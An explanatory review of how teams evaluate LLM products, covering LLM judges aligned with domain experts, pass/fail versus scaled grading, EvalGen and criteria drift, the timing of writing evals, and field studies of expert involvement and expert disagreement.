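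*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on reports written by AI research assistants, using 2,593 criteria written by people. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised the judges' agreement with experts on pass/fail grading by 1 to 3 percentage points. Having an LLM expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. The examples were only a few words in brackets, so they are weak evidence about full critiques, but the drop after LLM rewriting is a good reason to keep the expert's own wording.

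### More than 90% agreement

Husain ran the judge and sent Carter a spreadsheet with each request, its query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used the differences to revise the judge's prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries. Other teams have automated this kind of prompt revision (see the section on Salesforce and PromptOps).

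Raw agreement is informative here because about half the queries were bad. With an even split, 90% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.8, and sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 80%. But as the product improves and bad queries become rarer, a larger share of the judge's fail verdicts will be false alarms.

Carter's standard changed too. When he read the judge's reasoning, he realized, "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases." This was useful for Honeycomb, but it makes the 90% agreement harder to interpret. The spreadsheet showed Carter the judge's verdicts, so some of it may have come from him moving towards the judge. A team can avoid this by having the expert grade first and read the judge's critiques afterwards.

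Husain also doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the expert on queries set aside until the prompt was finished, which is the final test *AI Evals* now recommends. The judge may have agreed with the expert more often on the queries used to revise its prompt than it would on new ones.

This case also involves only one expert and one product, and the account comes from a consultant to the project. Database queries are short and formal, so an expert can point to the exact fault, which is harder with something like legal advice. Husain says he has helped more than 30 companies set up their evals. He has seen the method fail when a product promises to do anything a user asks, when teams leave out the expert or the critiques, and when they expect more agreement than is feasible. He doesn't report how often it fails.

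### Pass/fail or a scale

Husain wants teams to start with pass/fail verdicts, partly because graders use scales inconsistently. He also argues that a team with an average helpfulness score of 3.4 doesn't know what to change, while a failed output comes with a reason. In the data he has analysed, scale scores tend not to correlate with the expert's verdicts, though he gives no figures. Yan also finds 1-to-5 scales hard to calibrate for both people and LLMs. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, he recommends pass/fail for objective criteria, such as faithfulness to a source, and comparisons that allow ties for subjective ones, such as concision.

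*ResearchRubrics* offers the most direct support. Nine experts and three judge models graded reports against each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured agreement by macro F1, which averages a score for precision and recall over the possible verdicts, and got values between 0.53 and 0.57. When they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

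Sharma, Zhang and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But merging two of the three verdicts removes every disagreement over which of the two applies. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would score 0.33 with three options and 0.50 with two, so much of the improvement could be due to having fewer options. The people whose verdicts were merged had also chosen among three options, whereas Husain makes his expert choose between two.

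The result can also depend on how researchers treat the middle verdict when they reduce three verdicts to two. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the tool calls of AI agents, did this by counting every middle verdict as correct. GPT-5.4 had given that verdict 28% of the time, and its score rose by 12 percentage points. The correlation between the old and new rankings of the judges was only 0.03.

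Pass/fail verdicts also discard information. If good replies get better and bad ones get worse, the verdicts don't change, so the pass rate stays the same. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, constructed 14 such changes in a judge's scores for maths and science answers. All 14 were visible with three grades but none with pass/fail verdicts.

This loss of information weakens Husain and Shankar's argument that a scale needs more data to detect a change. If scores follow a normal distribution and a team splits them into two groups at the median, it needs about 57% more examples to detect a small shift in quality than it would with the original scores. A scale needs more data only when graders use it so inconsistently that the noise outweighs the extra detail.

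The lost detail matters most when a team must choose the best of several outputs. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. When judges could only accept or reject, responses tied for first place on 77–78% of the prompts, so the choice between them was random. Ties fell to 60–66% with a 1-to-5 scale and 40–47% with a 0-to-100 scale. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 values on the 0-to-100 scale, mostly multiples of five.

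Gondara and colleagues therefore recommend either scale over pass/fail. However, they measured the quality of responses by GPT-4's scores rather than people's. They also trained models on the selected responses and found no detectable difference in results between the formats.

It is less clear how consistently people use scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items. The students' average scores were closest to the LLMs' average scores on a 0-to-5 scale. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on that scale, 0.805 on a 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on a 0-to-100 scale.

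Li and colleagues did not test pass/fail grading. On their 0-to-5 scale, the students' average rating had a reliability of 0.957, which implies about 0.65 for a single student. The single-student figure is the closer comparison for Honeycomb, which had only one expert.

Asking narrower questions may matter more than how many grades a judge can choose from. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open questions in biomedicine, replaced free scoring on a few broad qualities with a fixed checklist for each question. The correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, even though the checklist allowed "partial" as a verdict. The comparison did not include human graders.

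An earlier experiment separated the two effects. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on a scale with lists of yes/no questions, using 12 models that are now old. On summaries of news articles, the judges' agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa for several graders, was 0.19 with 1-to-5 scores, 0.28 when the researchers converted those scores to pass or fail, and 0.48 with the yes/no questions. The conversion therefore closed only about a third of the gap. Lee and colleagues caution that yes/no answers suit long texts less well, since part of a text may be clear and the rest confused.

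Pass/fail with a critique is still a sensible default for a team that wants to know whether an output is good enough and what to fix. The critique records details that the verdict leaves out, such as the missing confirmation in the flight example. But the pass rate won't show those details, so someone has to read the critiques. For choosing among several acceptable outputs, a scale or a direct comparison works better.

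### Where failures gather

Once the judge agrees well enough with the expert, the team can run it on many more traces and split the failure rate by feature, situation and type of user. Husain illustrates this with figures for a shop's assistant, which are not Honeycomb's data:

| Request | Failure rate, new users | Failure rate, expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Order tracking, several matches | 24% of 42 | 18% of 38 |
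| Order tracking, no match | 75% of 20 | 23% of 30 |
| Contact search, several matches | 23% of 35 | 20% of 32 |
| Contact search, no match | 68% of 25 | 21% of 28 |

The overall failure rate is about 31%, but failures are concentrated among new users whose search finds nothing. They account for 18% of the traces and about 42% of the failures. Their 75% failure rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%, but it is clearly higher than the rate for expert users. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

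The judge can also be wrong more often for one group than another, so a person should read the failed traces before the team changes anything. In Husain's example, a new user asks about an invalid order number, ABC123. The pipeline retrieves the correct format and a note that new users should check their confirmation email. The reply mentions neither and only asks the user to check the number. Retrieval worked, so the team should change the prompt that tells the model how to use the results. Husain sorts 20 failures by cause in this way and attributes 8 to missing guidance for the user.

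### When to write a narrower judge

The Honeycomb judge gives each query one overall verdict. Carter and his colleagues could use the verdicts to see how often queries failed, but they would have had to read the critiques to count a particular fault. Husain writes a narrower judge only after error analysis has shown that a fault deserves one, such as when an assistant often cites the wrong source. If code can detect the fault, he uses an assertion instead.

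In the slowest-trace example, code can easily detect that a query doesn't group by `trace.trace_id`, but deciding whether the request called for that grouping can take judgment. If nearly all requests that call for it contain the word "trace", a rule that looks for the word may be good enough.

Husain thinks most of the value comes from reading the data, and calls building a judge a "hack" that gets people to do it. Carter's account supports this, since without a judge the team found Query Assistant's early faults in a table and removed many of them with code. Neither Husain nor Carter reports how much the judge improved Query Assistant. Husain suggests starting with error analysis alone if the developer is also the domain expert and can read enough outputs in a few hours.

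## EvalGen: grading outputs changes the criteria

Reading the Honeycomb judge's critiques made Carter realize that he had been inconsistent. Shankar and colleagues observed something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?*, in which nine people who build LLM pipelines graded outputs with a tool called EvalGen. They called this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade.

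EvalGen builds on SPADE, which derives assertions from prompt edits without the developer's input on which criteria matter. EvalGen adds that input and uses the developer's grades to choose between several versions of each assertion.

### How EvalGen works

EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. One pipeline in the paper writes descriptions of Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. A developer would check it in five steps:

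1. GPT-4 reads the pipeline's prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as "contains no links". The developer can also write criteria by hand, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. The developer edits the list and decides whether code or an LLM should check each criterion.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. EvalGen immediately runs each one on all the outputs and discards those that crash.
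4. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. The developer can set a ceiling on the false failure rate, and a criterion may end up with no acceptable assertion.

The developer will grade only a small share of the outputs, so it matters which ones EvalGen shows. It looks for outputs that are probably bad by using each assertion's selectivity, which is the share of outputs that pass it. Failing an assertion that nearly every output passes is a stronger warning than failing one that rejects almost everything. Each output e therefore gets a score:

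σ(e) = Σ selectivity(f) × (1 − f(e))

Here f(e) is 1 if the output passes assertion f and 0 if it fails. An output that fails two assertions, with pass rates of 95% and 10%, scores 1.05. This formula has 1 − f(e) where the paper prints f(e), because the printed version would add up the pass rates of the assertions an output passes, while the paper explains that an output with no failures scores 0.

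EvalGen alternates between outputs with high and low scores so that the developer sees both bad and good ones. In ten trials of 16 grades each, random selection gave erratic results, while choosing by score consistently produced assertions that fitted the whole dataset better. Alternating was not always better than taking the highest or lowest scores.

### The alignment score

To decide which candidate best matches the grades, EvalGen computes an alignment score from failure coverage (C) and the false failure rate (F):

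alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

This is the harmonic mean of failure coverage and one minus the false failure rate. One passage in the paper omits the "one minus", which would reward false alarms, but the appendix gives the correct formula. With a coverage of 0.33 and a false failure rate of 0.10, the score is 2 × 0.33 × 0.90 / 1.23, or 48.29%, as the paper reports.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an assertion that never flags anything scores 0 rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give.

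A weakness of the method is that users grade whole outputs, while each assertion tests only one criterion. EvalGen reasonably treats an output with a thumbs up as meeting every criterion, but a thumbs down doesn't identify which criterion the output failed.

Suppose product descriptions are limited to 300 words, and a developer grades eight outputs good and eight bad. The good ones are all under 250 words. Four of the bad ones are over 300 words, and the other four are within the limit but quote a hostile review. Two of those four are 280 words long. An assertion with the correct limit of 300 catches four of the eight bad outputs and scores 67%. An assertion with a limit of 250 also catches the two 280-word descriptions and scores 86%, so EvalGen would keep the wrong assertion. Four of the nine people in the study asked for a way to grade each criterion separately, which would solve this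 problem but take more of their time.

### The comparison with SPADE

The researchers ran both tools on two pipelines that used GPT-3.5. One extracted facts such as symptoms and medication from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations, and was supposed to leave out personal details. The other wrote the product descriptions. Two of the researchers graded every output, and their grades served as the correct answers.

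| Pipeline | Tool | Assertions | Failure coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (84 outputs, 27 bad) | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48.29% |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48.29% |
| Products (100 outputs, 49 bad) | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66.46% |
| Products | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54.35% |

EvalGen matched SPADE on the medical pipeline and caught about 12 more bad outputs on the product pipeline. It used 16 grades per pipeline, while SPADE had the grades for every output. Some of SPADE's assertions tested things the researchers didn't care about, such as a neutral tone in the medical extracts. Others were too crude, such as searching for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed" to detect negative remarks about a product. EvalGen instead used an LLM to check whether the description was entirely positive.

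These results are weak in absolute terms. On the medical pipeline, where leaked personal information was a common fault, both tools missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. On the product pipeline, EvalGen flagged about 36 bad descriptions and 20 good ones, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

Flagging half of all outputs at random would score 50%, slightly more than either tool scored on the medical pipeline. That comparison is a little unfair to the tools, which caught 33% of the bad outputs, while random flagging with a 10% false failure rate would catch only 10%. SPADE's assertions for the product pipeline were much closer to chance, flagging 49% of the bad descriptions and 39% of the good ones.

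The false failure rate for products was high because the researchers raised the ceiling on it from 10% to 40% for both tools, after finding that SPADE had no acceptable set of assertions at 10%. They do not report how EvalGen would have done at 10%.

The smaller number of assertions is also unremarkable, because EvalGen keeps one assertion per criterion and the researchers gave it only three criteria for the medical pipeline and four for the product pipeline. They knew the data well, since two of them had graded all of it, and a developer who picks criteria after a glance at the outputs may do worse. The comparison suggests that a well-informed person can improve on GPT-4's list of criteria, but two pipelines are too few to say by how much.

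### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

For the user study, the researchers recruited software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants through a Twitter post. All had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. The study's pipeline used GPT-3.5 to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Its prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of assertions they liked, thinking aloud as they worked.

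Six of the nine participants began by asking for suggested criteria, and a seventh did so after writing one. The other two graded five to ten outputs before asking for suggestions, and both found this very useful. While grading, one of them discovered rules that were not in the prompt. All but one of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it and wanted EvalGen to make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

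The researchers report two forms of criteria drift in the same five participants. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

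Several participants went back to change earlier grades. Another twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades, so those labels followed a standard the participant no longer held.

Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but they disagreed about how to apply it to a tweet containing "#Nike". One wanted Nike left out of the output, while another wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched for the # character. This matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading couldn't help because all the candidate checks implemented the same interpretation. A third participant, who was also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

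At the end, participants rated their agreement that the assertions aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The researchers attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The ratings don't show this, since the five participants named in connection with criteria drift gave an average of 4.0 and the other four gave 3.5, a difference that means little with so few people. Poor assertions and having participants grade whole outputs could also explain the low ratings.

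The way participants checked the assertions may have made their ratings too generous. EvalGen showed a table of the results for all 100 outputs. Eight of the nine participants checked only the outputs that each assertion had marked as failing, which reveals false alarms. Only one participant read the table row by row, which can reveal bad outputs that every assertion had passed.

### Two claims in criteria drift

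Criteria drift combines two claims. One is that grading helps people state criteria they already hold. The participant who wanted Nike left out may have wanted this all along and only needed an example to notice that "no hashtags" didn't express it. The other is that some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks like a case of this, because the participants relaxed the rule after seeing the model's outputs.

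If only the first claim is true, an expert's criteria should settle after enough grading, and the team can then rely on them. If the second is also true, a new model or prompt can change the criteria again, even with the same expert and product.

Shankar and colleagues believe the second claim and doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria. They compare graders to judges in court, who keep meeting cases that existing rules don't cover, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors. The analogies are plausible, but a 40-minute session can't show whether criteria settle over weeks.

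Even the proper-noun example is ambiguous. The two participants may have lowered their standard, or they may have written "all" without thinking about exceptions and never wanted a strict rule. To test these explanations, an experiment could give two groups outputs from different models and ask each group to write criteria. Both groups would then see all the outputs and revise their lists. If grading only reveals existing criteria, the lists should become similar. If the lists still differed, the outputs each group saw first had probably shaped its criteria.

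Some changed grades may also be noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of overall quality was only 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The relative importance the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility remained stable.

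People can apply the same criteria and still give different grades. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one scientist's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the scientist's view had changed. A team that sees an expert reverse a few grades should therefore ask why before rewriting a criterion. But noise does not explain everything in the EvalGen study, because participants also named new criteria and described how they wanted to change old ones.

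### Later evidence

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) returned to the problem with a team that overlaps with EvalGen's. The researchers first watched 12 practitioners use an LLM to score items such as job applications, essays and descriptions of injured patients. The participants discovered their criteria gradually as they read the scores, and the paper identifies nine who struggled to take in the variety of the data. One participant wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be complete.

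The researchers then built Attune, which doesn't ask the user for criteria at the start. An LLM compares pairs of items and gives reasons for each preference. Attune merges these reasons into a list of criteria, then finds the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. Users can edit the criteria and scoring rules, or drag an item to a different score.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. All of them changed the list of criteria early on, adding one or two or deleting up to three, but they rarely returned to it. This fits the first claim, that people mostly need help to find and state their criteria. Attune's list already reflected the data, so the experts may have had less left to discover.

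But the experts spent most of their remaining time changing how Attune turned the criteria into scores. In Attune, relaxing "all" to "most" would count as changing a scoring rule, not the criterion, so the second form of drift may have continued as rule changes. The experts also worked with a fixed set of items, while a pipeline produces new outputs whenever the team changes the model or prompt.

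Experts in another study made most of their changes before they saw any outputs. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers drafted criteria, and experts in teaching made them more descriptive. When the experts later saw the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores, they disagreed with several scores but made only minor edits to the criteria.

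Szymanski and colleagues say the changes stayed small because the experts could not rerun the judge to see what an edit would do. People may keep a criterion they doubt if they have no quick way to try a better one, so the small changes may not count against criteria drift.

Neither study compares people who graded first with people who wrote criteria first. The evidence that people revise their criteria now comes from more than nine participants and more than one task, but only a few examples support the claim that criteria depend on the outputs seen.

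### Whether to write evals before seeing outputs

Criteria drift is central to a dispute about when to write evals. One side recommends writing them before the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2024 version of this advice on his weblog: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." The tests then serve as an executable specification, a description of the required behaviour that a computer can check.

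Anthropic gives practical reasons for writing tests early. Two engineers can read the same requirements and disagree about an unusual case, and they have to settle it to write a test. A team that waits too long has to infer its original requirements from a running product. When a better model comes out, a team that already has tests for a planned feature can rerun them to see whether the feature has become possible.

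*AI Assurance* (2026) goes further by treating the evaluation dataset as the team's specification of the system's behaviour. On this view, a system that covers every written requirement is still unfinished until it meets the dataset's criteria.

This approach works best when someone already knows the right answer. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of sorting IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". A person can label the ticket "My monitor won't turn on" before any prompt exists, and code can compare the model's answer with the label.

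Established professional rules are another good case. Chopra and colleagues tested a program that automatically improves scoring prompts, using 86 simulated patients whom clinicians had graded by severity. With a hand-written prompt, the LLM matched the clinicians' scores for 36% of patients. Adding one graded example for each severity level raised this to 46%, while starting from the dataset's written guidelines gave 78%. A team that already has such guidelines would waste time rediscovering them by grading. On a task that involved judging how relevant products were to a search, however, the three figures were 54%, 54% and 56%, so written guidelines don't always help this much.

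Criteria drift is another reason to write tests early. If people relax their standards to fit what the model produces, they can compare the new standards with the ones they wrote beforehand. It may be sensible to accept a list of entities from tweets when only most of them are proper nouns, but a hospital should not tolerate more leaked patient names because its model leaks them often.

Husain and Shankar recommend doing error analysis before building evals, except for constraints known from the start. Their strongest argument is that an LLM judge takes a lot of expert labelling, which is wasted if the fault it checks for never occurs. They also recommend a cost-benefit check before building any eval, which a team can't do properly without knowing how often the fault occurs. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing a rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake.

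The EvalGen study partly supports this side. The prompt left out some rules that participants cared about, and five of the nine participants wanted criteria they had thought of only while grading. The comparison with SPADE also shows what can happen when no one rejects the useless criteria an LLM derives. Shankar led the EvalGen study and co-wrote the advice, so the two sources aren't independent.

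Husain and Shankar also see a finished eval as a specification. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, they describe good judge prompts as living product requirements, but they arrive at those requirements after reading traces. In OpenAI's guide for businesses, by contrast, a team of technical and subject experts defines what "great" means and maps example inputs to the outputs they want before error analysis begins.

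The guide on web.dev similarly begins with broad goals and adds more specific measures as problems appear. In its example, a tool that suggests blog post titles keeps using the same phrases, so the team adds a measure of variety, which few people would think of before seeing the repetition.

Even some advocates of evaluation "from the start" grade outputs before they write tests. An O'Reilly article that uses the phrase describes an education startup whose assistant answers students' questions. The startup first decided who the assistant was for, which questions it should handle and what counted as success. Subject experts then marked answers as helpful or not and gave reasons. The team built its first automated test suite only after that, from answers an expert had accepted. The startup is a composite of several clients, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

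How much detail to write down before the first output exists is still disputed. The EvalGen study shows that a list of criteria written in advance is likely to be incomplete and that people need an easy way to revise it. It does not show that writing the list first does harm. Seven of the nine participants started with criteria and could still change them, and the two who graded outputs first also refined theirs later. The study did not measure whether either order led to a better pipeline.

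The study may also overstate how much criteria change in real projects, because its participants were testing someone else's pipeline, with no customers and no established standard for a good list of entities. A support lead who has handled refunds for ten years would probably start with firmer criteria, but Carter knew his product well and still found that his judgments were inconsistent.

A direct test would have similar teams build the same product, some writing evals first and others starting from outputs, and compare the results. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) favours writing tests first and proposes a protocol for comparing that approach with writing the prompt first or adding benchmarks afterwards.

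Until someone has run such a comparison, it makes sense to decide the order separately for each criterion. On the first day, the refund assistant's team can write a test for the legal limit on refunds, because no output should change that limit. The team should work out the details of "explains a refusal clearly" after the support lead has read some refusals.

When a criterion changes, earlier grades may no longer be valid. Suppose the support lead grades 60 replies and then decides that a refusal must name the relevant rule. Some replies that passed should now fail, and a judge tuned on the old grades together with new ones would learn a mixture of two standards. Husain describes a tool that reduces the work of regrading by checking earlier records whenever the person grading finds a new kind of fault. The team should also record why the criterion changed, so that it can tell whether the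 change came from a better understanding of what customers need or was a concession to what the model happens to produce.

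## Field studies: how teams work with domain experts

Critique shadowing and EvalGen both need someone who knows the subject to grade dozens of outputs, and that person's time can be hard to get. At the university teaching centre that Szymanski and colleagues studied, the experts found grading so tedious that the developers took it over.

### A teaching centre's chatbot

The centre belongs to a private university in the United States, and its consultants advise teaching staff. In the summer of 2025, three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot meant to give similar advice. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks, observed its work for 70.8 hours, and interviewed the developers and experts.

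The developers first needed examples of good consultations. Recording real ones might have discouraged staff from speaking openly, so they staged conversations with four volunteers, but these yielded too little usable material. They then built a simulator in which an LLM played a teacher asking for help and an expert typed the replies. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 dialogues with it. That was still too few for fine-tuning, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on these. They had no time to check the synthetic dialogues before training on them.

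The developers drafted the judge's criteria from online guides to good practice but found the draft generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft in a shared document. The experts often lost track of the task and described what they wanted from the chatbot instead of improving the criteria. One said it would have helped to see the criteria beforehand.

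The team then asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers, so it could compare their grades with the judge's. An expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. When this proved too tedious, the developers did the grading themselves, because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

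The experts shaped the wording of the criteria, but the judge learned to apply them partly from grades that developers gave based on what they thought an expert would say. Szymanski and colleagues don't report how closely the developers' grades matched the experts', so we can't tell how much of the experts' judgment was lost.

The developers also gave less weight to criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these didn't distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This makes sense for choosing between models, but in a regression suite, a criterion that every answer meets today can still catch a fault after the next change.

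### What other teams do

The teaching centre is a single case, and the study ended before the chatbot's release. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, cover more ground in less depth. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products, in organizations with anywhere from fewer than five people to more than 500. The products included clinical documentation, legal research and voice systems for cars. The interviewees described ten kinds of evaluation work:

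| Activity | Interviewees, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Consulting domain experts | 15 |
| Turning broad goals into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |
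| Documenting methods | 6 |

Van der Maden and colleagues think informal checks are a sensible response to software whose good outputs are hard to define in advance, whereas prior studies treat them as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Some of these checks are fairly systematic. For example, a designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person, and recorded scores in a large spreadsheet.

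Only three interviewees used LLM judges, for example to check whether answers were grounded in the retrieved documents. Others had considered judges and rejected them. The only reason the paper gives is a data scientist's view that the method was a "black box" whose verdicts nobody could trace. The technical lead at the teaching centre made the same complaint about scores without a justification, and found that adding to the prompt could change them. Having the judge write a critique before its verdict, as the Honeycomb judge does, partly answers this objection. An interviewee at an educational platform used an LLM only to point out specific weaknesses and made the final decision himself.

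*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found wider use of LLM judges. It combined 20 case studies of AI agents with a survey covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 52% used LLM judges and 74% relied on human evaluation. Every case-study team that used a judge also had people review outputs. Both studies recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so neither gives a reliable figure for the industry.

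### Microsoft in 2024

An older study suggests that combining LLM judges with people is not new. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them about work on LLM features. Teams often had to invent their own metrics, and some consulted specialists such as linguists to decide what to measure. Many used LLM judges, which the paper calls validators.

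| Practice | Adopted | Satisfied | Did not find it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom metrics developed with experts | 57% | 55% | 2% |
| LLM validators | 50.6% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| Written rubrics and scoring rules | 33.8% | 33.1% | 0.7% |

The satisfied respondents are a subset of the adopters, so about 93% of those who had tried validators were satisfied, including people who found them only "somewhat useful". In the same survey, 65.6% reported that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable and often needed several attempts. Interviewees called the validators "flaky", and some teams used them for a first pass before human review. Others used a validator where code would have been better, such as for checking the syntax of generated code.

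Fewer than 3% of the people the researchers emailed responded, and the models are now old. The study found that 76.6% of respondents reported manual work, but Van der Maden and colleagues misquote this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

### Scores that nobody can act on

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap. One interviewee asked what her team should do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

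The paper gives two causes. Feedback can be valid but too general, as when a young Black woman testing a training chatbot found it patronizing. The developers hadn't noticed this, and they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. A low score can also come from any of several components. One data scientist described having to develop a separate set of tests to find out which combination of components was responsible.

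The team in the groundedness example had also never agreed what it would do at any given score, and better diagnosis wouldn't solve that problem. The team could have decided this before measuring anything.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three remedies, drawn from the teams that coped best and from earlier research:

- Before building a component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust.
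- Ask experts to explain why an output failed, and keep a shared log of what the team learns.
- Change one thing at a time and record the effect.

Nobody has tested whether these close the gap, but they fit well with error analysis. If the refund assistant gives the wrong deadline in 12 of 100 replies, the developers can open those 12 traces and see whether the search step retrieved the wrong policy. However, changing one thing at a time can miss improvements that need two changes together, such as a new model and a prompt rewritten for it.

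### One expert or several

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain argues for a single principal expert, partly for consistency and partly because an expert who has shaped the product feels some ownership of it and is more likely to approve the result. *AI Evals* adds that having one decision-maker prevents conflicts that can paralyse a team. If a team seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be too broad in scope. The guide makes an exception for large organizations that work in several fields or cultures.

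Both sources suggest a psychologist as the expert for a mental health chatbot. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows how much could depend on which specialist a company picks. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a rubric and discussing their differences, then rated 360 responses from four LLMs on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings was still only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality. This measure also falls when the outputs are all similarly good, so it may exaggerate the disagreement.

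But the psychiatrists' reasons show that much of their disagreement was real. They differed most over boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was content if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A rated 4, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

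A company would conclude that its chatbot handled boundaries well if it hired only Expert A, but that the chatbot nearly always failed if it hired only Expert C. In either case the labels would be consistent, and the company would not know that its conclusion depended on which expert it had hired.

The psychiatrists also disagreed widely where mistakes are most dangerous. The paper's summary says they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but its breakdown shows slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The mean deviation between ratings was 0.602 points for those responses and 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts.

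Experts agree much better on some tasks. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatments for clinical cases, and their averaged ratings had a reliability between 0.75 and 0.94. Averages are more reliable than individual ratings, so we have to convert these figures before comparing them with the psychiatrists'. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

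rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Working backwards with k = 5 gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, still well above the psychiatrists' range. Agreement was highest on diagnosis and lowest on how to take the medicine.

The formula also shows what a team gains from more raters. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling session. A single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, so the formula gives about 0.7 for the average of nine experts' ratings. Averaging helps if the experts share a standard and apply it unevenly, but in a dispute like the one between Experts A and C, more raters would only show how many people hold each view.

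Several experts can also catch problems that one expert would miss. The developers of the training chatbot needed someone else to tell them it was patronizing. Some decisions are also outside the principal expert's authority. A support lead may be the best judge of whether a refusal is clear, but can't waive a legal duty to give a refund.

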